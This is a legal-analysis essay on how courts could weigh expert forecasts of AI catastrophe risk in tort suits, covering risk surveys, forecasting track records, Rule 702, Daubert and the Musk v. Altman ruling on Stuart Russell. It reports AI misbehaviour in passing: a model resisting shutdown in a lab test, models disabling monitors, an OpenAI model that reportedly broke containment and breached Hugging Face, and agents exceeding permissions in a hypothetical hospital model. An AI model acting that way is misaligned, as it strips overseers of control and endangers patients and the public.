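Most of the older evidence comes from surveys of AI researchers. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had recently published at leading AI venues. One version of the main question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) found that the middle 90 percent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.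 The plaintiff's expert will quote the mean and the developer's expert will quote the median of the same set of answers.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, from the group behind the survey, addresses the concern that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The organizers wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 15 percent responded, which is respectable for a survey of that size. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The strongest evidence is that respondents who had given little or no previous thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as the full sample, 5 percent. That is a good answer to the charge of activism, but the developer could argue that the figure may not owe much to expertise, since it stays the same when the people who have thought hardest about the subject are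 excluded. The survey is now three years old, and AI Impacts was still promising the 2024 results in October 2025.

Self-selected groups give very different answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard a slightly altered version of the same question. Before anyone spoke, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent band, about ten times the researchers' median. The paper attributes the gap partly to who attended.

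Individual estimates vary even more, and they come only from people who chose to make them public. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 99.9 percent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to less than 0.01 percent, for the neural-network researcher Yann LeCun. The list is second-hand and mixes estimates of extinction with estimates of permanent disempowerment, so a court should ask for the original statements.

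In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction above 10 percent within a decade, as the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported in September. A plaintiff suing Anthropic would certainly quote Hubinger, and Anthropic would reply by quoting the rest of the same statement, in which Hubinger judged current models to be low-risk. The release in dispute involves a current model, whereas the extinction estimate also covers models developed later in the decade.

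Current sceptics tend to dispute the speed of events more than AI's importance. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (also November 2026), calls AI transformative but argues that human and organizational change will set the pace of its effects.

A lawyer who asks AI models for a neutral opinion will get more consistent answers, but they probably won't be independent of human opinion. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 models in November 2026. The median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of models answered between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18 percent of the explanations, and Kauk thinks the answers largely repeat what people have already written.

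### What the researchers asked

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. The median answer to the general version was 5 percent. The median was 10 percent for a narrower version, which asked only about cases in which humans prove unable to control advanced AI. The narrower event can't be more likely, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The respondents' answers were therefore inconsistent as a group, although no individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version. A cross-examiner could use this inconsistency to challenge the forecasts.

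The format of the answer may matter even more. AI Impacts recounts an experiment from the tournament's report in which respondents first read examples of rare events, such as a one-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their extinction estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower. AI Impacts replies that the effect has appeared only once, to its knowledge, and that someone who privately thinks the chance is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not to 5. This reply seems right, but until somebody repeats the experiment, a developer can argue that survey results partly reflect how people respond when asked for a percentage.

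The deadline can affect a forecast more than the choice of forecaster does. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was 0.02 percent by 2030 and 3 percent by 2100, a factor of 150. The superforecasters' median for 2100 differed from the experts' by only a factor of eight.

Some of 2026's most alarming headlines result from a low threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if current practice continued. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a one-in-five chance that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm that could kill millions. LEAP's experts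 put the chance of catastrophe by 2030 at only 1 percent, even with rapid AI progress, but they were forecasting a catastrophe hundreds of times larger.

The study's definition of catastrophe includes financial losses of more than $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, according to MIT Sloan. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, so five such years would exceed $100 billion even if no one died. The experts also considered a second scenario, in which governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. That scenario is closer to the legal test, and a careful plaintiff would use its figures.

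### Rival pictures of how AI develops

People still disagree when they answer the same question, with the same deadline, after weeks of discussion. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts in April and May 2023. They asked both groups for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. The worried group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, though three of the six members who lowered their estimates credited the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to pay to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

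Neither figure measures what experts in general think. The organizers picked people because they disagreed, and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried experts. If a lawyer tells a judge on this basis that "experts put the risk at 25 percent," opposing counsel will probably challenge the claim.

The study is more useful for its findings about the disagreement. The two groups disagreed about what would follow the arrival of powerful AI. The worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90 percent and the worried group at 88 percent. Misunderstanding did not cause the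 disagreement, since each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The two groups reached those dates from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried group started from the history of more intelligent species, such as humans, driving others to extinction. The two groups nearly agree about the next thousand years, with medians of 30 and 40 percent for a set of very bad outcomes that includes extinction and a collapse in human well-being. That agreement is of little use to a plaintiff, because most of the sceptics' risk falls centuries after any period a court would consider. A plaintiff could make more use of one sceptic's remark that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

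The sceptics said that demonstrations would change their minds. One of the best tests the participants found was whether METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI had developed capabilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The participants expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. Axios mentions that in July 2026 an OpenAI model broke containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A single breach doesn't satisfy that test, but a plaintiff's lawyer should ask a sceptical witness whether it changed their estimate and, if it didn't, what would.

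### Track records

So far, the people who did best on short-range questions have not tended to give higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk than other forecasters. If they had, a judge could reasonably favor their view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks forecasts on the 38 of 172 tournament questions that had known answers by September 2025. Across all subjects, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was close to zero.

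Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance, and the experts 8.6 percent. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and the experts 24.6 percent. A developer will reply that the same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and carbon capture, and that individual forecasters were less accurate than a simple forecast of no change.

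Later forecasts show signs of the same caution about AI. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, on September 8, 2026 (Live Science). This doesn't make the 60 percent forecast an error, but the solution came 14 years before the deadline, which is a wide margin.

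LEAP's experts link AI's speed to its danger, although misjudging one does not necessarily mean misjudging the other. Their estimate of mass death by 2100 is five times higher if progress is rapid. A plaintiff can therefore argue that people who keep underestimating the pace should give the rapid scenario more weight than they do.

People who worry about catastrophe can also be good at short-range forecasting. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a group in which three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. The group's median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks of AI research skill were mostly right. This helps to rebut the suggestion that such people ignore the facts, though it is only weak evidence that they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

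### A forecast whose condition came true

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, comes closer to what a court could use because it specifies a cause, a harm and a single year. In it, 46 experts in biosecurity and biology estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3 percent, and 1.5 percent assuming AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

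The experts gave the 1.5 percent figure while imagining a capability several years away. If they learned that an existing chatbot has it, some might conclude that the test was easier than they had supposed. The figure may therefore not be their current estimate, and the plaintiff needs a witness who will stand by it today. Only the increase of 1.2 percentage points is due to AI, and it covers all developers' models combined.

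The study also gives the developer some of the best evidence available on the effect of care. The experts estimated a yearly risk of 1.25 percent if AI lets half of all non-experts make live influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent, close to the original baseline, when they assumed that AI companies guarded against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and that the law required firms that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. The plaintiff can answer that no developer can pass a screening law, and that the lower figure is not evidence of the risk where no such law exists.

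### Whether the numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a probability deserves no authority without a method behind it. An insurer can count accidents among similar drivers, and an astronomer can estimate the risk from large asteroids because thousands of small impacts and some physics show how frequency falls with size. Extinction by AI has no comparable past events and no such theory, so they call estimates of its probability "feelings dressed up as numbers". Even among the tournament's AI experts, the middle half of estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent.

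A forecaster's record can't fill the gap, they argue, because ordinary scoring barely detects exaggeration of very small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never goes below 1 percent. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts before the first was 95 percent likely to have the better Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. That setup is somewhat unfair to forecasters, because in a tournament everyone answers the same questions, which removes most of the noise and cuts the number needed to roughly 100,000. The argument still holds, since no human forecaster has a record anywhere near that long.

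Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear catastrophe are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also push estimates up, because they impose an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens. The superforecasters' very low figures in 2022 are hard to reconcile with a strong upward bias, though they don't rule one out.

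Forecasters concede much of this. Hadshar says it is unclear how accurate the tournament's long-range forecasts will be, and AI Impacts calls its survey results rough estimates that need closer study. Their main reply is that nobody can avoid guessing. Whether a government restricts a technology or leaves it alone, it is acting on a guess about the risk, and AI Impacts prefers the stated guesses of thousands of informed people to the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. It adds that even an unreliable survey can refute the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

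This reply works less well in court than in a legislature. A judge, like a legislator, has to decide one way or the other, but in court the plaintiff carries the burden of proof. If the numbers are worthless, p is unproven and the developer wins, whatever the true risk. But the developer can't easily argue that all such probabilities are meaningless and then offer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as the right one.

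A single percentage doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, shows that a witness who says "25 percent" could mean that a quarter of the evidence points to catastrophe and three-quarters points away from it. The same answer could come from a witness who has 0.1 percent worth of evidence for catastrophe, 0.3 percent against it and no idea about the rest. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong their evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against. Either side's lawyer could ask a witness both questions.

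## Getting expert testimony admitted

In federal court, a plaintiff can use an expert's forecast only if the judge first finds it reliable enough to admit as evidence. If the expert estimates a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, the developer will ask the judge to exclude that testimony. A plaintiff with no admissible evidence of the risk will usually lose on summary judgment, before any trial.

### What Rule 702 requires

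Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows expert opinion from a witness who has the necessary knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. In the current text, which Trial Magazine (2025) reprints, the opinion must also meet four requirements:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
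- (c) the testimony comes from reliable principles and methods;
- (d) the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

An amendment that took effect in December 2023 states explicitly that the party offering the witness must show that the opinion "more likely than not" meets all four requirements. That burden already existed, but *Daubert*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision behind the modern rule, mentions it only in a footnote. According to the account in Open Casebook, the rules committee wrote it into the text because some courts had failed to apply it. Those courts had left juries to weigh problems such as a thin factual basis or a badly applied method. The amendment also changed requirement (d), which used to concern how the expert had worked and now concerns the opinion itself. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (National Academies, 2025), part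 of the manual that federal judges consult on scientific evidence, explains that this change is meant to stop experts from claiming more than their methods support. For example, an expert could use a test showing that a model can disable its monitors to support the claim that the monitors are fallible, but not to support a 20 percent chance of extinction.

The plaintiff's burden in getting expert testimony admitted is separate from the burden of proving the risk element. For admission, the plaintiff has to show that the expert's method is probably reliable, but not that the resulting estimate is probably right. A judge who suspects that an expert's estimate of a 5 percent chance of catastrophe is too high should still admit it if the expert used a sound method. The judge may also admit testimony from a developer's expert who puts the chance at 0.1 percent.

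Requirement (a) covers relevance, which lawyers in this context often call "fit". An expert can meet it without giving an opinion about the defendant. *United States v. King* (2018) was a prosecution of a clinic for handing out painkillers. An appeals court accepted a medical expert who could not say that any single prescription was illegitimate, because the testimony showed how the clinic differed from an ordinary one. An expert on frontier models in general can help a judge in the same way.

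### *Daubert*, *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire*

For most of the twentieth century, many American courts asked only whether other scientists in the field generally accepted the expert's method. The test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), a case about an early lie detector. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, families claimed that the anti-nausea drug Bendectin had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court ruled that general acceptance was no longer the only test, and that judges had to examine the reliability of scientific evidence for themselves. It suggested five things to consider:

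- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, or has done so;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards control how people use it;
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it.

Forecasts of AI catastrophe do poorly on testability and known error rate. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 before the trial, so nobody knows how often such forecasts are wrong. The forecasts do better on publication. Their general acceptance is in dispute, since Narayanan and Kapoor reject the practice of putting numbers on such events. But these factors are flexible, and a judge may admit an opinion that fails some of them.

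When *Daubert* returned to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, the judges added a consideration, whether the experts' opinions grew out of research done independently of the lawsuit. The Bendectin experts' opinions didn't, and the plaintiffs lost. This consideration favors AI plaintiffs, because most research on AI risk began years before anyone thought of using it in court.

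The next case, *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), is probably the most dangerous for a plaintiff with an AI forecast. Joiner blamed his lung cancer on PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited a study in which infant mice exposed to PCBs developed a different cancer, along with four studies of people. Two of the four found no statistically significant link, one didn't mention PCBs, and the last involved people also exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court saw an "analytical gap" between this evidence and the experts' conclusion, and said a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit*, or bare word. Justice Stevens dissented in part, arguing that the experts could reasonably draw a conclusion from all the evidence together even if no single study supported it.

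The gap between evidence and conclusion could be wider in an AI case. An expert might cite a laboratory test in which a model resisted being shut down, and conclude that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone by 2100. The expert would need evidence or argument for each step from one model's behavior in an artificial setting to a prediction about future models in the real world.

A plaintiff can't avoid these decisions by basing the expert's testimony on experience instead of science. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), a tire expert had invented a four-factor test for telling whether a tire failed because of a defect or because the driver had underinflated it. Some of the factors pointed to underinflation, but he still blamed a defect. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of his testimony and extended the reliability requirement to every kind of expertise. Experts must show in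 court "the same level of intellectual rigor" that they would show at work. The Court allowed that experience alone can sometimes be enough, and gave the example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff. Anyone can test that skill with samples, but there is no comparable test for an expert's sense that the chance of extinction is 10 percent.

Under *Joiner*, appeals courts may also overturn a trial judge's ruling on an expert only for an abuse of discretion. Two judges could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same AI expert, and both rulings could survive appeal.

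### Three possible witnesses

Suppose the hospital families define the catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people within two years of a model's release. They could try to prove its probability with testimony from a computer scientist, a forecasting researcher or an engineer.

The computer scientist has studied AI for thirty years and will easily qualify as an expert. She puts the risk at 5 percent, but the developer's lawyer will ask why the figure isn't 2 percent or 10. If she can answer only that 5 percent reflects her overall judgment, *Joiner* allows the court to reject the estimate because only her word supports it.

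The expert could leave out her probability estimate and explain only how agents come to exceed their instructions, why existing safeguards sometimes fail, and what access an agent would need to harm patients. A judge would probably admit all of this, but somebody else would have to supply the probability. If she keeps the estimate, she has to show where it came from. She might begin with the record of serious computer failures in hospitals, adjust it for what agents can now do, and say how much each piece of evidence changed her estimate. It would help if she had published the same estimate, with the same reasons, before any lawyer contacted her.

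The expert may also be able to testify to a minimum probability. The plaintiff only has to prove that the risk reaches the threshold, so "at least 1 percent" could be as useful as "5 percent", and it is easier to defend. Nobody knows the threshold before the judge rules, so she could say how confident she is that the risk exceeds 0.1 percent, 1 percent and 5 percent.

Other people can examine the forecasting researcher's method. She chose a panel, asked everyone the same question, combined the answers by a rule fixed in advance, and published the results. Courts regularly hear from survey researchers in trademark cases, but there the dispute is about what shoppers believe, because one side wants to show that they confuse two brands. The hospital families want to use the panel's beliefs to prove a fact about the world, so they have to show that the panel is good at judging such facts. Its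 record on questions whose answers are now known helps show that its forecasts for the next few years are reliable, but is much weaker evidence for its forecasts about 2100.

Her evidence is stronger on foreseeability. If hundreds of specialists said in a published survey that they expected serious accidents, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen one. The accuracy of their percentages matters little for this purpose.

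The expert's other weakness is fit, because the published surveys are so broad. She could fix this by asking a new panel about the risk from one release by a careful developer over two years. That survey would fit the case, but it would lose the advantage of independent research because she would have conducted it for the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit softened its position on this in *Wendell v. GlaxoSmithKline* (2017), holding that opinions formed for a lawsuit can still be reliable. If she can't find a sponsor with no stake in the case, she could at least publish her questions and scoring rule before collecting any answers.

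An expert must also keep up with the literature. In a 2022 case about diabetes drugs, the Ninth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an expert who had not independently reviewed the studies published in the four years before his report. Rule 702 binds both sides, so the same objection applies to a developer's witness who relies on the superforecasters' 2022 figures and ignores what the Forecasting Research Institute has published since. A developer can, however, win without calling an expert.

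The engineer breaks the accident into steps and estimates each one. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s, so the general approach is familiar to regulators. With invented numbers, a simple model for the hospital case might use:

- N, the amount of use: 500 hospitals for two years, or 1,000 hospital-years;
- r, how often an agent seriously exceeds its permissions: 0.2 times per hospital-year;
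- f, the chance that safeguards and staff fail to stop it in time: 1 in 100;
- s, the chance that an unstopped incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people: 1 in 100.

The expected number of such disasters, λ, and the probability P of at least one are

λ = N × r × f × s = 0.02, and P = 1 − e^(−λ) ≈ 2%.

This model is useful in court because the parties can test much of it even though the disaster has never happened. It predicts about 200 serious excesses over the two years, and about two that nobody stops in time. If the developer's incident logs show 20 excesses instead of 200, r is ten times too high and the risk falls to about 0.2 percent. The families may need a court order to get those logs. Without them, a court could reject the engineer's opinion, as happened to two experts in *Stephens v. Union Pacific* (2019) who blamed a man's cancer on asbestos from his father's work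 clothes. The Ninth Circuit rejected their opinions because neither had any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work.

The later steps are the weakest because they have the least data. If f and s could each be three times higher or lower, P could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 16 percent. The steps may also be connected. An agent that gets around its permissions may be better than average at getting around its monitors, so the engineer has to estimate f from incidents in which agents got around their permissions, not from ordinary software faults. He also has to assume that the developer takes reasonable care. Records of past hospital outages could narrow s, and drills could narrow f. The engineer should give the judge the full range and say which step widens it most.

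None of this works nearly as well for human extinction. An engineer can draw the steps but would have to guess the probabilities of most of them, so the combined probability would also be a guess. The families are therefore better off asking an expert about a hospital disaster than about extinction.

### Stuart Russell in *Musk v. Altman*

A federal judge in Oakland, California, faced some of these problems in 2026. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming they had betrayed the company's charitable mission by turning it into a business. Musk's lawyers hired Stuart Russell to testify about the dangers of AI. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook.

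OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Stuart Russell's testimony. In its motion, OpenAI called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Altman had signed the same 2023 statement as Russell, which called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. That was embarrassing for OpenAI, but it has no bearing on whether Russell's method was reliable.

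In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, March 25, 2026), the judge found Russell qualified, noting that he had studied AI for nearly fifty years, and admitted three of his four opinions.

| Russell's opinion | Ruling | Likely use in an abnormal-danger claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is powerful and transformative | admitted | little, since a technology can be transformative without being very dangerous |
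| 2. Without investment and further progress in understanding and controlling AI, it presents substantial risks of misuse, systemic effects and malfunction | admitted | supports the existence of a risk, but gives no probability |
| 3. Companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AI at or above human level in nearly everything) despite the risks | admitted | helps more with negligence, because it suggests why a developer might be careless |
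| 4. If nobody adequately addresses the risks, they could become catastrophic | excluded | supports severity, but gives no probability of its own |

OpenAI objected that Russell offered no opinion on the company's safety practices. The judge replied that he could still help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments. OpenAI also objected that his third opinion rested only on his own assertion and an anonymous news article. The judge found that his experience and his evidence of massive private investment in AI were enough to support an opinion about incentives.

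The judge excluded Russell's fourth opinion because it cited other people's estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Musk's side had confirmed at the pretrial conference that Russell did not adopt those estimates as his own. The judge wrote that an expert cannot be a mere "conduit" for hearsay, meaning statements made out of court by people whom the other side can't cross-examine. She also relied on Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof.

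The Local News Matters account of that conference gives a different impression of where the numbers came from. OpenAI's lawyer reportedly told the judge that Russell had determined a risk of 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, and that he had no scientific basis for it. That would come to between 10 and 26 percent over the decade. Musk's lawyers did not put a figure on the risk, and said that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that a risk existed.

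Russell's pretrial testimony of December 2, 2025, may explain the confusion. Asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk, he called it "the right question" and later said that doing so was very difficult, according to PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. He mentioned a 25 percent estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, said he didn't know where Acemoglu got it except that it was a "best guess", and added that leading AI scientists and executives gave figures in the same range. A 25 percent risk over ten years is about 2.8 percent a year. OpenAI's lawyer may have attributed to Russell a yearly version of other people's estimates.

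By the time of the hearing, Musk's lawyers had no good way to get the numbers admitted. They were hearsay if Russell disowned them, and if he adopted them, he would have to defend estimates whose origin he had said under oath he couldn't explain. Before an expert first testifies under oath, a plaintiff's lawyers should settle whether the expert will offer a number and how the expert arrived at it.

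The same order shows that a court can admit an imprecise estimate if the expert explains how he reached it. Musk's damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, estimated that 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value came from Musk's contributions. No established science produces such a figure, and OpenAI attacked the method. Gonzalez Rogers replied that the issue was not whether she agreed with Wazzan but whether his method was unreliable or lacked sufficient facts. She thought he had adequately explained the estimate, which started from Musk's share of the money contributed before he left in 2018. At the earlier hearing, Local News Matters reported, she had pressed Musk's lawyers on Wazzan's competence and seemed satisfied when she learned that he had worked as a venture capitalist. The comparison with Russell isn't exact, because valuing a start-up is a more settled skill than forecasting extinction. But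 Wazzan gave reasons for an estimate of his own, while the extinction figures were not Russell's own and he gave no reasons for them.

### What the jury heard

The lawyers returned to the subject on April 30, before the jury came in. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, had prepared a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. He argued that the order had barred only numerical estimates (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). That reading was plausible, because the order's reasoning was mostly about the borrowed probabilities. The judge rejected it and told him that Russell could not discuss a catastrophic or extinction event at all.

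"This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," she said, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). She accepted that there were risks and said a federal court might one day hold a trial on them. She also noted the irony that Musk was building a company in the same field.

Russell testified on May 4. He told the jury about racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachments lead them into psychosis (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*). He also said that the first company to develop artificial general intelligence would have a very large advantage, and that this winner-take-all contest was itself a threat to humanity. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026) adds cybersecurity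 and misalignment to the list.

The jury still heard about extinction from Musk, who testified that AI "could also kill everyone" when explaining why he had helped to found OpenAI. He was describing his own motives, so he didn't need a reliable method. Such testimony can show what someone feared, but a plaintiff can't use it to prove how large the risk was.

The jury later found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, DW reported. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The judge's ruling on Russell doesn't bind other judges, but it gives lawyers on both sides a good idea of what to expect.

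### What would change if risk were the issue

Gonzalez Rogers excluded the subject of catastrophe partly because Musk's case was about a charity. In the hospital families' suit, the families have to prove the size of the risk, so a developer couldn't call it a distraction. The Rule 403 balance would also shift toward admitting the evidence, because it would have much more probative value. OpenAI's lawyer had argued that talk of extinction would make jurors worry about themselves and their families. That concern would still be legitimate in the families' case, and a careful judge might let an expert discuss a hospital disaster but not extinction.

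The objection to borrowed numbers would remain whatever the subject of the suit, but Rule 703 partly answers it. The rule lets experts rely on inadmissible information if experts in their field would reasonably do the same. In *Nicholson v. Biomet*, the court let a biomedical engineer draw on medical literature and reports that were technically hearsay. A computer scientist could likewise use the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys as one input to her own estimate. She would have to read the methods, explain why she trusts some results more than others, and say what she added, rather than just read out the median.

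Rule 703 also bars the side that calls the expert from revealing any of those inputs that are inadmissible to the jury, unless their value in helping the jury assess the opinion substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect. A list of famous people's extinction estimates would probably fail that test. The forecasting researcher would be a much safer source because she can answer questions about how she produced her own results.

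Even Russell's second opinion, which the judge admitted, would need rewriting. It describes the risks that AI presents "without investment and further progress" in understanding and control. A developer would say that the opinion doesn't apply to it because it is investing heavily and making progress. The families could reply that if control depends on scientific advances that nobody has made yet, today's developers can't achieve it however careful they are. That is close to what the Third Restatement requires, and their expert should say so directly. They would still need a probability, or some other way to show that the risk is highly significant.

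### When the judge decides

This gatekeeping exists mainly to protect juries, but in most states a judge decides whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Rule 702 still applies when a judge sits alone, though appeals courts let the judge apply it more flexibly. In *United States v. Brown* (2005), the Eleventh Circuit reasoned that judges have less need to screen testimony that only they will weigh. In *In re Salem* (2006), the Seventh Circuit let a judge hear the expert first and decide about reliability afterwards. The judge still can't base a finding on an unreliable opinion. A judge might therefore hear a weak forecast and give it no weight, but the expert would at least have a chance to explain it.

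A jury can remove that flexibility even if its findings don't bind the judge. The jury in *Musk v. Altman* was only advisory, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* explained before the verdict, but the judge still kept the catastrophe evidence from it. The hospital families could face the same problem if they also claim negligence, because a jury would normally decide that claim. They could ask the judge to hear the catastrophe evidence separately, without the jury present.

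The judge may not need a witness for every fact. Federal Rule of Evidence 201, which controls when a court may accept a fact without proof, covers only "adjudicative" facts, which concern the particular parties and events. A judge may learn general, or "legislative", facts from books, government reports or the parties' briefs. The classic example is the brief Louis Brandeis filed in *Muller v. Oregon* (1908), which defended a limit on women's working hours with many pages of reports on health and factory conditions.

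Plaintiffs could cite published surveys in their brief to show how dangerous frontier models are in general, without having to qualify anyone as an expert. But to show how often the defendant's own model escaped its monitors, they would need evidence admitted in the ordinary way. A plaintiff who defines the activity broadly may therefore have an easier time getting material before the judge, even though a broad definition includes many models that never hurt anyone.

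The families should be careful about relying on this. A judge who can read the surveys can also read Narayanan and Kapoor, and nobody gets to cross-examine either. An appeals court may also read the same material and reach its own view. The Supreme Court doubted in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986) that appeals courts owe a trial judge's findings on legislative facts the usual deference. Some judges will also be uncomfortable deciding something this contentious from documents. A sensible plaintiff would put the surveys in the brief and still call a witness who can defend them.

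### State courts

Rule 702 governs only federal courts. Abnormal danger is a matter of state law, and families who sue in state court must meet that state's rules on experts. Many states follow *Daubert* or a similar rule, while New York, Pennsylvania, Illinois and Washington still use versions of *Frye*. Under *Frye*, the judge can more or less count heads, as the National Academies put it, instead of examining the science. The result may then depend on which experts the judge counts. Researchers who study forecasting broadly accept the practice of combining expert estimates, but computer scientists are more divided about whether it works for AI catastrophe. The engineer would have the least trouble, because his step-by-step method is old and widely used, even if his numbers are new.

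California matters most, because several of the largest developers have their headquarters there. Its courts apply a general-acceptance test to new scientific techniques, under *People v. Kelly* (1976). The leading case on expert opinion more broadly is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012), in which a small maker of dental implants claimed that the university had ruined a clinical trial of its product. The company had earned about $100,000 in 1998. Its expert reasoned that it was as innovative as the industry's leaders, compared it with them, and estimated its lost profits at between $220 million and $1.2 billion. The trial judge excluded the estimate as speculative, and the California Supreme Court upheld that decision. It said that judges should check whether the expert's material logically supports the conclusion, but should not choose between competing expert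 opinions.

A developer would cite *Sargon* against any forecast that depends on a debatable comparison, such as the argument that AI will treat humans as humans have treated less intelligent species. The engineer's model is less open to this challenge because it uses the defendant's own incidents.

California may be slightly more lenient than the federal court was with Russell about experts citing other people's numbers. In *People v. Sanchez* (2016), the state's Supreme Court barred experts from repeating hearsay about the events and people in a particular case, but let them relay the general background knowledge of their field. A published survey about AI as a whole looks more like background knowledge than like a fact about one hospital. The families could therefore argue that their computer scientist may report the survey's results, though she would still have to show under *Sargon*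 that the results support her own conclusion.

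## Evidence that does not depend on forecasts

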